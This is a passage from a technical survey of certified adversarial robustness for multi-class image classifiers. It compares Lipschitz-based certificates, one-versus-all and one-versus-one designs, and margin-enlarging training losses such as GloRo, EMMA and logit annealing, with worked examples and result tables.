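The curvature certificate must be optimized separately for each rival, so a full check on CIFAR-100 takes 99 optimizations per image. To save time, Singla and Feizi considered only the ten classes with the highest scores, which leaves nine rivals. They give no argument that covers the other ninety classes.

Even the lowest-scoring class can have the nearest boundary, as in the three-class linear example above. The smallest radius over nine rivals is never less than the smallest over all 99, so the reported 39.27% is an upper bound on what the full check would have certified. The difference may be small, since classes outside the top ten usually trail by a wide margin, but Singla and Feizi do not report measuring it. The CIFAR-10 results include all ten classes, so they do not have this problem.

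A test that needs less computation could cover most of the skipped classes. The slope of softplus is at most 1, so the Lipschitz constant of the head's score difference for classes c and j is at most ‖U‖ · ‖u_c − u_j‖, where U is the hidden layer's weight matrix and u_c and u_j are rows of the output layer. If c's margin over j divided by this bound is at least the claimed radius, j's score cannot exceed c's within that radius. Only the classes that fail this test would need the full optimization.

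### What rescaling the scores changes

As with a single two-class score, multiplying all K scores by the same positive number leaves every certified radius unchanged. But it does change training, because cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the correct class, and this probability depends on the absolute size of the margins.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network with 100 classes has a certified radius of 36/255 on an image. Its margin is 0.2. If the other 99 classes have equal scores, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 1.2%. The loss is 4.4, barely below the 4.6 it would be if all 100 scores were equal. A probability of 50% would require a margin of 4.6, and so a radius of 3.25, which is 23 times the original radius. Multiplying all scores by 50 raises the margin to 10 and the probability of the correct class to 99.6%.

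The scale therefore determines how large a radius must be before the loss levels off. If the scale is too small, the loss keeps rewarding larger margins even when they are already sufficient. If it is too large, the loss levels off while the radii are still small, which may be what happened when Singla and colleagues let the rows grow.

Multiplying the scores by a fixed factor has a lasting effect only if training cannot undo it. Losch and colleagues multiplied the scores in GloRo's loss by various factors and found little or no effect on accuracy. GloRo does not fix the norms of its layers, so the optimizer can compensate by changing the weights. With a 1-Lipschitz trunk and a final layer whose rows have length 1, the optimizer cannot enlarge the scores this way.

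### Slack control

Losch and colleagues designed a loss that takes the scale into account automatically. Before applying softmax, it divides each score difference by its pairwise constant, so the result is a distance in the input space. For two classes, let d be this distance, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. The loss uses the following probability for the correct class:

1 / (1 + e^(−(d − ε)/σ)), with σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

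This probability is p at the decision boundary, ½ at radius ε and 1 − p at radius 2ε. p controls the slack, which is how lightly the loss penalizes images that are too close to the boundary. For an image exactly on the boundary, the loss is 6.9 if p = 0.001 but only 0.9 if p = 0.4. In a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, raising p from 0.01 to 0.8 reduced ordinary accuracy from 80% to 68%. Certified robust accuracy was highest, at 61.9%, when p was 0.4.

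Losch and colleagues report the largest Lipschitz constant over all pairs of classes. The table compares their loss with their reimplementation of GloRo on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Certified robust accuracy is again measured at radius 36/255.

| Dataset | Loss | Largest pairwise constant | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 7.4 | 77.4% | 59.6% |
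| CIFAR-10 | Slack control | 72.1 | 77.6% | 61.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 3.9 | 39.5% | 23.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Slack control | 288.3 | 39.8% | 25.9% |

The constant for Tiny-ImageNet is 74 times as large, yet the network certifies more images because its margins grew even more. A large constant therefore indicates poor robustness only when the margins are small. Losch and colleagues consider the constant after calibration, 1/σ, more informative because it reflects how sharply the probabilities can change. For the Tiny-ImageNet network, they give it as 10.6 in a table and 7.3 in the text. Both values are higher than GloRo's 3.9, which supports their view that earlier losses made the decision boundaries too smooth.

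The new loss also helped some networks with 1-Lipschitz layers. On CIFAR-100 it raised CPL's certified robust accuracy from 33.4% to 36.3%, but SLL's only from 36.5% to 36.6%. SLL's original loss already included a fixed scale and a margin offset, which its layers could not undo.

With their own loss, Losch and colleagues found that an unconstrained final layer worked slightly better than Last Layer Normalization. This makes sense because dividing by the pairwise constants already cancels any scaling shared by all the rows.

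## Separate scorers for each class: one-versus-all and one-versus-one

The networks in the previous section compute all K scores together. One can also split a K-class problem into two-class problems and give each its own scorer, a function that outputs a single number. In one-versus-all, scorer i separates class i from all the others, and the classifier usually predicts the class with the highest score. In one-versus-one, each pair of classes has its own scorer, which votes for one of the two, and the classifier predicts the class with the most votes.

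### Costs and certificates

One-versus-all scorers can share a trunk and differ only in their final-layer rows, or each can be a network of its own. One-versus-one needs K(K − 1)/2 scorers. The number of networks to store is:

| Design | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-all, shared trunk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-versus-all, separate networks | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One-versus-one, separate networks | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |

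Training one-versus-one networks takes less computation than the last row suggests, because each network trains only on the examples of its two classes. Each example is therefore used to train K − 1 networks, compared with K for separate one-versus-all networks.

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) describes both schemes for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap. One-versus-all often produces unbalanced training data. With 1,000 equally large classes, each scorer has 999 negative examples for every positive one. One-versus-one avoids this and is more common for these machines, but the vote can end in a tie.

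The choice of design also determines which certificates are available. Bounding K networks separately gives the per-class constants L_i and therefore the per-class certificate. A shared trunk also allows the row-difference formula, which usually gives a larger radius because it reflects similar classes' dependence on the same features. Two separate networks may respond to a perturbation in the same way, but separate bounds cannot account for this.

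For one-versus-one, let f_cj be positive when class c beats class j, and let M_cj be its Lipschitz constant. If c beats every other class at x, then

minimum over j ≠ c of f_cj(x) / M_cj

is a certified radius. Within it, c keeps all its K − 1 votes, and every other class has at most K − 2 because it loses to c. This resembles the pairwise certificate, but f_cj does not have to be the difference between two class scores.

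### Two decision rules for one-versus-all

Suppose each one-versus-all scorer is 1-Lipschitz and is meant to be positive for its own class and negative for all others. There are two natural ways to turn the scores into a prediction.

The *sign rule* predicts class c only if F_c is positive and all other scores are negative. Otherwise it gives no answer. Applying the two-class certificate to each score gives the certified radius

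min { F_c(x), minimum over j ≠ c of −F_j(x) }.

The *largest-score rule* predicts the class with the highest score. By the per-class certificate, its certified radius is half the margin.

Half the margin is never smaller than the sign rule's radius. Let r be the highest-scoring rival. The sign rule's radius is the smaller of F_c and −F_r, while half the margin, (F_c − F_r)/2, is their average. An average is at least as large as the smaller number, so the two radii are equal only if F_c = −F_r. The result also holds for scorers with other Lipschitz constants, because (F_c − F_j)/(L_c + L_j) lies between F_c/L_c and −F_j/L_j.

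For example, let the input be a single number x, with the scores

F_1 = 0.4 − x, F_2 = x + 0.4, F_3 = −0.5.

At x = −0.5 the scores are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.5. The sign rule certifies a radius of 0.1 and the largest-score rule certifies 0.5, and both radii are exact. At x = −0.4 the second score reaches zero, and the sign rule no longer assigns a class. The largest-score rule predicts class 1 until x = 0, where the first two scores tie.

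Subtracting the same number from every score changes the sign rule's radius but not the margin. In the example, subtracting 0.4 gives 0.5, −0.5 and −0.9, and the sign rule then also certifies 0.5. The largest-score rule in effect chooses the best threshold for each input.

The sign rule can still be useful when some inputs belong to none of the classes, because it can leave such inputs unlabeled. Its certificate also provides the additional guarantee that no rival's score becomes positive within the radius.

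### A disagreement about one-versus-all

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) use one-versus-all to argue that classifiers with large certified radii exist. They start with two classes and assume that any two examples with different labels are more than s apart. Their score is 1 at each positive example and −1 at each negative one. The score changes linearly to 0 at a distance of s/2 from each example and is 0 everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant is 2/s, and it has the correct sign whenever an example is perturbed by less than s/2. They extend the result to more classes in one sentence, using a set of one-versus-all classifiers.

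Huster and colleagues also measured how far apart the classes are. For 95% of the examples, the nearest example of another class was at least 4.06 away in MNIST and 4.58 away in CIFAR-10. Some classifier therefore certifies those examples at half these distances, which gives radii of about 2.03 and 2.29. The CIFAR-10 radius is about 16 times the usual test radius of 36/255. But they expect their construction to generalize poorly to new inputs. The two-layer networks they trained on MNIST had much weaker certificates, computed from the Lipschitz constants of score differences and not from separate scorers.

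Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, a study of 1-Lipschitz networks, reject one-versus-all as a way to extend a two-class training loss to more classes. With more than two classes, the predicted class is the one with the largest score, so the decision boundary is generally not the set where one scorer equals zero. They conclude that one-versus-all "fails to yield meaningful certificates" and instead train on the difference between the correct class's score and the highest rival score.

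Their objection is correct for the value of a single scorer. In the example above, F_1 is 0.9 at x = −0.5, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.5, so 0.9 is not a valid certified radius.

It does not apply to half the margin, which is a valid radius for any 1-Lipschitz scorers, however they were trained, and which Béthune and colleagues use themselves. It also does not refute the extension by Huster and colleagues. At a training example of class c, their construction gives F_c = 1 and every other score −1. The margin is 2 and each Lipschitz constant is 2/s, so the per-class certificate gives 2/(2/s + 2/s) = s/2, the radius they claim.

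### Signed distances lose no radius

The per-class certificate can even be exact for every input and any number of classes. Take any classifier and call the set of inputs that it assigns to class i region i. Let the score F_i(x) be the signed distance to the edge of this region:

- If x is inside region i, F_i(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input outside it.
- If x is outside region i, F_i(x) is minus the distance from x to the region.

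Von Berg et al. and Béthune et al. both prove that these scores are 1-Lipschitz. The argument is the one used earlier to show that every decision boundary has scores with an exact pairwise certificate, except that the edge of region i replaces the decision boundary.

Now suppose x lies in region c, at distance d from the decision boundary.

1. The nearest input outside region c is d away, so F_c(x) = d.
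2. That input belongs to a rival region, and no rival region is closer. The highest rival score is therefore −d.
3. The margin is d − (−d) = 2d, and half of it is d.

The scores from that earlier proof are 0 for every class except the predicted one, and with them the per-class certificate can be as little as half the true distance. Using signed distances as the scores gives the full distance. In the earlier example, where class 1 lies below 0, class 2 between 0 and 4, and class 3 above 4, the signed distances at x = 1 are −1, 1 and −3. Half the margin is then 1, which is the true distance.

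With exact signed distances, the sign rule and the predicted class's score alone each also give the full radius. Béthune and colleagues' objection matters in practice because separately trained scorers rarely define the same set of regions. Where their regions overlap or leave gaps, the zero levels no longer mark the boundary.

The scores must measure distances to the regions of one common classifier, not just to each class's own examples. Suppose class 1 has one example at (0, 0), class 2 has one at (2, 0), and each class's score is minus the distance to its example. The boundary is then the line x₁ = 1. At (0, 5), the scores are −5 and −5.39, so half the margin is only 0.19, but the distance to the boundary is 1.

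This makes it hard to train each scorer independently of the other classes. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) learns the signed distance for a single class by training a network to separate that class's examples from a distribution that fills the rest of the input space, except for a gap of width 2ε. Scorers trained this way need no examples from other classes, so one could add a new class without retraining the old scorers. But each scorer measures distance relative to its own class's data, and the half-margin certificate could give a smaller radius, as in the example.

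### Networks built to output the distance

Boczko and Young proposed using signed distances for two-class classification in *The Signed Distance Function* (2005), before most of the work on adversarial examples. On linear problems, simple versions of their method made on average half as many errors as standard support vector machines.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, extended the idea to multi-class neural networks. In their "signed distance classifier", every difference F_i − F_j is the signed distance to the set of inputs where those two scores are equal, so the distance to the decision boundary is the whole margin rather than half of it.

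This definition requires every difference to have a gradient of length 1 wherever the gradient exists. In the example with three classes on a line, F_1 − F_2, F_2 − F_3 and F_1 − F_3 would each need a slope of 1 or −1. But the third difference is the sum of the first two, so its slope would have to be −2, 0 or 2. No classifier therefore satisfies the definition for these regions, although signed distances to the regions give the exact radius. One-versus-one scorers also avoid the problem, because f_13 does not have to equal f_12 + f_23.

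To approximate a signed distance classifier, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues used a trunk whose layers preserve the length of gradients and a final layer whose rows are all exactly 1 apart. They tried two versions of the final layer. One uses perpendicular rows of length 1/√2. The other starts from unconstrained rows and runs a few steps of numerical optimization to bring the distances between them all close to 1. They introduced the second because perpendicular rows make training harder when there are many classes.

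The second version, however, offers little extra freedom. K points that are all 1 apart form a regular simplex, and any two such simplices differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift. Rotating or reflecting perpendicular rows keeps them perpendicular. Shifting all rows by the same vector adds the same function to every score, which doesn't change the predictions or margins. So if the trunk has at least K outputs, both versions can represent the same classifiers. In the experiments, their average accuracies differed by at most half a percentage point. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and left datasets with many classes to future work.

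The new networks' certificates were tighter than those of three other 1-Lipschitz networks. On normalized CIFAR-10 images, the certified radius averaged 96% of the smallest adversarial perturbation that a search found, compared with 26% to 52% for the other networks. With pixel values limited to the range from 0 to 1, the figures were about 70% for the new networks and 34% to 58% for the others. But the new networks were less accurate, reaching about 72% to 73% on normalized images of the original size, while the others, in their original form, reached 78% to 79%.

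On images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, the new network had higher certified robust accuracy than the others at every radius tested, up to 0.5. But this comparison favours the new network. Enlarging images eightfold in each direction by repeating pixels also multiplies the distances between them by 8, so a radius of 0.5 becomes much easier to certify. The other networks first shrank the images back to 32 by 32 by keeping one pixel from each 8-by-8 block, so their radii did not grow. Summing the pixels in each block and dividing by 8 would also be 1-Lipschitz, and with suitably rescaled networks it would have made their radii eight times as large.

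### Why separate binary checks can miss a robust prediction

Certifying the binary scorers one at a time can fail to prove that a prediction is robust, even if each check is exact. Suppose a one-versus-one classifier has five classes and takes a single number x as input. Class 1 beats class 2 when 0.5 − x is positive, beats class 3 when 0.5 + x is positive, and always beats classes 4 and 5. The other comparisons never change: 2 beats 3, 3 beats 5, 4 beats 2 and 3, and 5 beats 2 and 4.

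At x = 0, class 1 has four votes. It loses to class 2 if x rises above 0.5 and to class 3 if x falls below −0.5, so it never loses to both at once. Class 1 always has at least three votes and no other class has more than two, so the prediction is class 1 for every x.

Suppose we try to certify a radius of 1 by checking each comparison separately. Class 1's results against classes 2 and 3 can each change within that radius, so only two votes for class 1 are certain. Class 2 or class 3 might also have two votes, so these checks cannot rule out a draw. We have to consider both comparisons together to prove that class 1 cannot lose both at once.

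The same kind of loss can occur within a single binary scorer. Ranzato and Zanella give an example of a support vector machine with two inputs, whose score is a constant plus four terms. They want to prove that the score stays positive when each input moves by up to 1 from the point (5, 1). Adding the separate ranges of the terms gives −9.23 to 12.74, which includes negative values and so doesn't prove this. A method that accounts for how all four terms depend on the same two inputs gives 0.20 to 3.07, so the prediction is robust.

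### Does splitting the problem help in practice?

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, tested whether networks with fewer classes are harder to fool. They chose one CIFAR-10 class as the target and adversarially trained networks with 2 to 10 labels, merging the remaining classes into one. To compare the networks fairly, they counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of the target class.

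Networks with fewer labels were more robust on average over 20 random orderings of the classes. Reducing the number of labels from 10 to 6 made little difference, but reducing it to 4 or 2 helped considerably. But with ordinary training and no attack, networks with more labels were slightly more accurate on the same two-class task.

They then trained ten separate one-versus-all networks and predicted the class with the highest score, a method they call ROBIN. The table compares ROBIN with a single ten-class network on CIFAR-10. The attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the loss while keeping it within the permitted distance of the original, here 0.5 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞.

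| Network | Norm | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ROBIN | Under attack, one network | Under attack, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | ℓ2 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| Small CNN | ℓ∞ | 63.3% | 58.5% | 30.3% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 89.0% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 76.6% | 80.5% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 90.6% | 88.3% | 61.2% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 80.7% | 84.7% | 43.9% | 44.7% |

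ROBIN did better under this attack in every row, but for the ResNets the gain was only about 1 to 2 percentage points. Under another attack, the single ResNet-50 did slightly better in ℓ∞ (62.0% vs. 61.4%).

None of these figures is a certificate, and a better attack could lower them. For the small CNN in ℓ2, ROBIN's result was 55.4% or 65.6% depending on the attack, a difference far larger than its advantage with the ResNets. Qian and colleagues explain that advantage by showing that the ten networks' gradients point in different directions, so a perturbation that fools one network rarely fools another. But differing gradients may also simply make adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find. To address this concern, they attacked the ten networks as a single differentiable model, which was only slightly more effective than attacking them individually.

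ROBIN also has ten times as many networks as its competitor. Qian and colleagues argue that size alone does not make a model robust, since ResNet-50 was about as robust as ResNet-18. But ten separate networks may behave differently from one deeper network, so this comparison is not conclusive. Qian and colleagues also tried one-versus-one, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was much lower.

Béthune and colleagues report the opposite result for 1-Lipschitz networks. They found that one-versus-all training gave lower robust accuracy and took longer than training on score differences, but they give no figures. They add that the scorers could be separate networks, though sharing a trunk did no harm in early experiments.

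A likely reason for the lower robust accuracy is that one-versus-all training imposes a stricter condition than the certificate needs. Suppose the loss penalizes any score that is not at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero. With scores of 0.9 and −0.1, it penalizes the second scorer, even though half the margin is already 0.5. A loss based on the score difference would not penalize this example, so training would concentrate on examples whose margins are still too small.

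## Training losses that enlarge the margin over every rival class

A certified radius depends on the margin as well as the Lipschitz constant, and making a network 1-Lipschitz does not make its margins large. Such a network could classify every image correctly with a margin of 0.01. The joint certificate would be valid, but its radius would be only 0.007, a twentieth of the usual test radius. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins over all K − 1 rival classes, because any of them may have the nearest boundary.

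Ordinary cross-entropy already does this to some extent. Let t be the correct class of a training image x, and let m_j = F_t(x) − F_j(x) be its lead over rival j, which is negative if j scores higher. Cross-entropy is then

log(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)), with the sum over all rivals j ≠ t.

Increasing any lead lowers the loss until the loss levels off, but this formula includes neither the Lipschitz constant nor the radius one wants to certify. Most of the losses below change the formula to account for one or both.

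### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

Hein and Andriushchenko keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty on the slopes of the score differences:

(1 / (n · K²)) · Σ_x Σ_i Σ_j ‖∇F_i(x) − ∇F_j(x)‖²

The first sum runs over the n training images and the other two over all classes. For the three-class linear classifier discussed earlier, the squared pairwise constants are 2, 0.4 and 0.8. Each pair counts twice, so the penalty is 6.4/9, or about 0.71. The double sum over classes equals 2K times the sum of the squared distances between the K gradients and their average, so K gradients are enough to compute it without going through every pair.

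The penalty gives all pairs the same weight, but an image's certificate uses only the pairs that include the predicted class. With ten classes, these are 9 of the 45 pairs, and with 1,000 classes, they are 999 of 499,500. Most of the penalty at any one image therefore comes from pairs that do not affect its radius. The penalty also measures slopes only at the training images, so a certificate still needs a proven bound. Hein and Andriushchenko report little or no loss of accuracy in their small networks.

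### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues build the desired radius c into the scores. The joint certificate reaches c if the correct class leads every rival by at least √2 · c · L. Lipschitz-margin training therefore adds √2 · c · L to every rival's score before computing the loss:

log(1 + Σ e^(−(m_j − √2 · c · L)))

The optimizer can reduce this loss by increasing the leads or by reducing L, since the estimate of L is a differentiable function of the weights. Estimating L takes about as much computation as adding one image to each training batch.

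The loss adds the same amount to every rival class, but Tsuzuku and colleagues note that one could instead add c · L_tj, which uses a separate pairwise constant for each rival.

The choice of c determines how much accuracy the network loses. A function that assigns the same scores to every input has L = 0, so its loss is log K for any c. If c is extremely large, such constant functions become optimal, although they are useless as classifiers.

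### Offset and temperature

In a 1-Lipschitz network L is fixed at 1, so the addition becomes a fixed offset ξ. Prach and Lampert introduced a loss in 2022 that combines such an offset with a temperature T, which rescales the scores:

T · log(1 + Σ e^(−(m_j − ξ)/T))

Like the fixed scale in the section on the final layer, T determines how large the margins must be before the loss levels off. If all rivals have equal scores, the correct class reaches a probability of 50% at a margin of ξ + T · log(K − 1), which grows with the number of classes. Lowering T reduces this margin but also concentrates the loss on the strongest rival. As T approaches zero, the loss approaches ξ minus the lead over that rival, or zero if the lead exceeds ξ.

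Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use T = 0.75 and ξ = 2 for most of their networks. Under the joint certificate, a margin of 2 corresponds to a radius of 1.41, ten times the usual test radius. No training image in their plot had a margin above 2.0, so this offset is better understood as a way to keep the loss from levelling off than as a radius the network is expected to reach.

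### GloRo's extra class

GloRo adds an artificial class, written ⊥, that means "not certified". If the network predicts class c and the desired radius is ε, the score of the extra class is

F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ c of (F_j(x) + ε · L_cj).

F_⊥ is the highest score that any rival could reach, relative to class c, within a distance of ε. If F_c is greater than F_⊥, the prediction has a certified radius of at least ε. The main text of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* uses the sum of the per-class constants, L_c + L_j, instead of L_cj, and an appendix proves the tighter pairwise version.

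GloRo trains with cross-entropy on all K + 1 scores. The extra class is never the correct answer, so the loss encourages predictions that are both correct and certified. The K − 1 rivals keep their ordinary scores in the loss, but only one of them determines F_⊥. A variant modelled on TRADES, an adversarial training method, gave better results. Its loss is the sum of ordinary cross-entropy and λ times the difference between the softmax probabilities with and without the extra class.

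*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* presents GloRo's focus on one rival class as an advantage over Lipschitz-margin training, because GloRo's loss does not penalize classes whose boundaries are far away. On CIFAR-10, the paper lists 77.0% accuracy and 58.4% certified robust accuracy for GloRo, compared with 63.1% and 38.1% for Lipschitz-margin training. It calls these ballpark figures because they come from different publications with different networks and data preparation.

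### EMMA

Two years later, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include all three of GloRo's, treats the focus on one rival as a weakness when there are many classes. Hu, Zou and colleagues recorded which rival had the second-highest score for each training image. During the first 100 passes through the data, this rival changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% of those in CIFAR-10. They compare the process to whack-a-mole because when training pushes one boundary away, another class becomes the closest, and progress against the first can be lost.

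Their loss, Efficient Margin Maximization or EMMA, raises the scores of all rivals at once:

1. For each rival j, calculate m_j / L_tj, the radius currently certified against that rival.
2. Limit this number to the range from 0 to ε, and call the result ε_j.
3. Add ε_j · L_tj to the rival's score and compute cross-entropy.

The loss adds nothing to the score of a rival that already beats the correct class, so training first has to make the prediction correct. If the correct class leads but the radius is still below ε, the loss raises the rival's score to F_t, the correct class's score. Once the radius exceeds ε, the loss adds the full ε · L_tj to the rival's score, and the loss falls as the lead grows further.

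The optimizer has to treat ε_j as a constant. Otherwise, for a rival whose radius is between 0 and ε, the adjusted score F_j + m_j would simply be F_t, and the rival would disappear from the gradient. If all rivals are in this range, all K adjusted scores are equal and the loss is log K regardless of the margins. With ε_j held constant, the gradient still pushes every rival's score down equally.

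Hu and colleagues also tried a fixed ε for all rivals, which amounts to Lipschitz-margin training with pairwise constants. This restricted the network so strongly that they had to reduce ε or use weaker data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) to avoid underfitting. The network then overfitted. They report that the overall results were worse than EMMA's but give no figures. EMMA starts with an ε of one tenth of the test radius and raises it to twice the test radius by the middle of training.

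### One training image with four classes

Suppose an image belongs to class 1 and the four scores are 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. The desired radius is 0.5, the joint constant is 1, and the pairwise constants between class 1 and its rivals are 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4.

Lipschitz-margin training adds √2 · 0.5 · 1, or 0.71, to each rival. For EMMA, the current radii are:

- class 2: 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, below 0.5, so the addition is 0.33 · 0.6 = 0.2;
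- class 3: 0.6/1.0 = 0.60, limited to 0.5, so the addition is 0.5 · 1.0 = 0.5;
- class 4: 1.2/1.4 = 0.86, limited to 0.5, so the addition is 0.5 · 1.4 = 0.7.

GloRo leaves the four scores unchanged and gives the extra class a score of 1.1, the largest of 0.8 + 0.3, 0.4 + 0.5 and −0.2 + 0.7.

| Method | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Extra class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 | – | 0.98 |
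| Lipschitz-margin training | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.11 | 0.51 | – | 1.48 |
| GloRo | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| EMMA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | – | 1.26 |

Lipschitz-margin training raises the logits of classes 2 and 3 above that of the correct class, although the pairwise certificate already reaches the desired radius against class 3. Most of the difference between the losses of Lipschitz-margin training and EMMA comes from the pairwise constants. With those constants and the full radius of 0.5 for every rival, the loss would be 1.29.

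The derivative of the loss with respect to a rival's score measures how strongly a training step pushes that score down. For classes 2, 3 and 4, the derivatives are 0.51, 0.15 and 0.08 under GloRo, and 0.28, 0.26 and 0.17 under EMMA. If class 3's score rose above 0.6, class 3 would replace class 2 in determining GloRo's extra score, and GloRo's strongest push would suddenly shift to class 3, while EMMA's pushes would change gradually.

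### Logit annealing

Certificate regularization rewards margins directly by subtracting γ times the margin from the cross-entropy loss whenever the prediction is correct. Singla and colleagues used it with their LipConvnets. Lai and colleagues object that the reward starts abruptly when the prediction becomes correct, which makes training less stable. The reward per unit of margin also never decreases, so images that already have large margins continue to influence training as much as those with small margins.

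Their alternative, logit annealing, reduces the loss for images with large margins. Let p be the softmax probability of the correct class after applying the offset and temperature. The loss is

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p, usually with β = 5.

The factor (1 − p)⁵ is 0.59 at p = 0.1 but only 0.03 at p = 0.5. An image with a high enough p therefore hardly affects training, so the network can improve on other images. On CIFAR-100, certificate regularization raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.275 and increased the variance of the radii by 37%. Logit annealing raised the median to 0.284 and increased the variance by only 9%.

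Lai and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about limited capacity. The theorem concerns a loss that is 1 for wrong predictions and falls to 0 when the margin reaches τ. This loss is at least the error rate on new inputs minus a sampling term and twice the network's complexity, so a network with low complexity cannot have large margins on all its training images.

However, the theorem is too weak to prove this for real images. Lai and colleagues bound the complexity by L/τ times the average length of the input vectors. A CIFAR image with all values at 0.5 has length 27.7, so with L = 1 and τ = 2 this bound is about 14. The theorem's lower bound subtracts twice that from an error rate, so it is negative and every loss of this kind satisfies it. Their observation that no training margin exceeded 2.0, even when they increased γ, is better evidence.

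The annealing factor's contribution is also unclear. On CIFAR-100, raising β from 1 to 7 changed certified robust accuracy at 36/255 by at most 0.24 percentage points. At 108/255, accuracy fell from 17.19% to 16.05%, as expected if the factor shifts training away from images with large margins. But the tests did not include β = 0, which would separate the effect of annealing from that of the offset and temperature.

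### What changing the loss gained

Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with GloRo's TRADES-style loss on an ordinary convolutional network and on LiResNet, measuring certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. Each residual block in LiResNet adds only a convolution to its input, so the block is linear and its spectral norm is its exact Lipschitz constant.

| Dataset | Classes | Network | Accuracy, GloRo | Accuracy, EMMA | Certified, GloRo | Certified, EMMA |
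|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Convolutional | 71.7% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | LiResNet | 79.6% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Convolutional | 53.4% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | LiResNet | 57.8% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | Convolutional | 42.2% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | LiResNet | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

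The main text of the paper gives 30.3% for the last row instead of 30.0%. EMMA helped more on the two datasets with many classes, but the gains were only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and ordinary accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.6 points. EMMA improved both figures slightly on CIFAR-10.

These results fit the explanation about changing rivals but do not establish it. EMMA differs from GloRo both in raising all rivals' scores and in adapting the radius, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Hu and colleagues measured the changes of rival only under GloRo's loss, so it is unknown whether EMMA reduced them. They did not run the comparison on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

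Compared with ordinary training of the same architecture, GloRo lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 77.0% on CIFAR-10, but only from 35.9% to 35.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The Tiny-ImageNet figures probably understate the drop, because the ordinary network stopped training after 58 passes through the data and GloRo's continued for 800.

For logit annealing there are results on ImageNet. Lai and colleagues changed only the loss of a LiResNet and trained it on the original images plus others from a generative model:

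| Dataset | Loss | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 87.0% | 78.1% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Annealing | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 61.0% | 48.4% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Annealing | 61.1% | 48.9% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet | Original | 50.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% |
| ImageNet | Annealing | 51.0% | 39.4% | 20.6% |

The gain at 36/255 grew from zero with ten classes to one percentage point with 1,000, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Without the generated images, annealing raised the ImageNet figure from 35.3% to 36.6%.

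Lai and colleagues compared the annealing loss with plain cross-entropy on a smaller LipConvnet. At a radius of 36/255, the annealing loss raised certified robust accuracy by 1.3 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. They conclude that the loss is more effective on larger datasets, but at 108/255 the gain was largest on CIFAR-10, at 3.4 points, followed by 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on Tiny-ImageNet.

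The first layers of their own network, BRONet, are not 1-Lipschitz by construction, so they combined annealing with EMMA's adjusted scores. This raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 by at most 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, but by 2.1 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.2 on ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points on all four datasets. However, annealing reduced certified robust accuracy at large radii on CIFAR-10, from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255 for the smaller BRONet.

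## Randomized smoothing with many classes

The losses in the previous section require a network with a known bound on its Lipschitz constant, which restricts its layers or its training. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, called the base classifier. It runs the base classifier on noisy copies of the input and predicts the most frequent class. The scores are the frequencies of the K classes, and the noise alone determines how fast they can change with the input.

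### The Lipschitz constant of a vote

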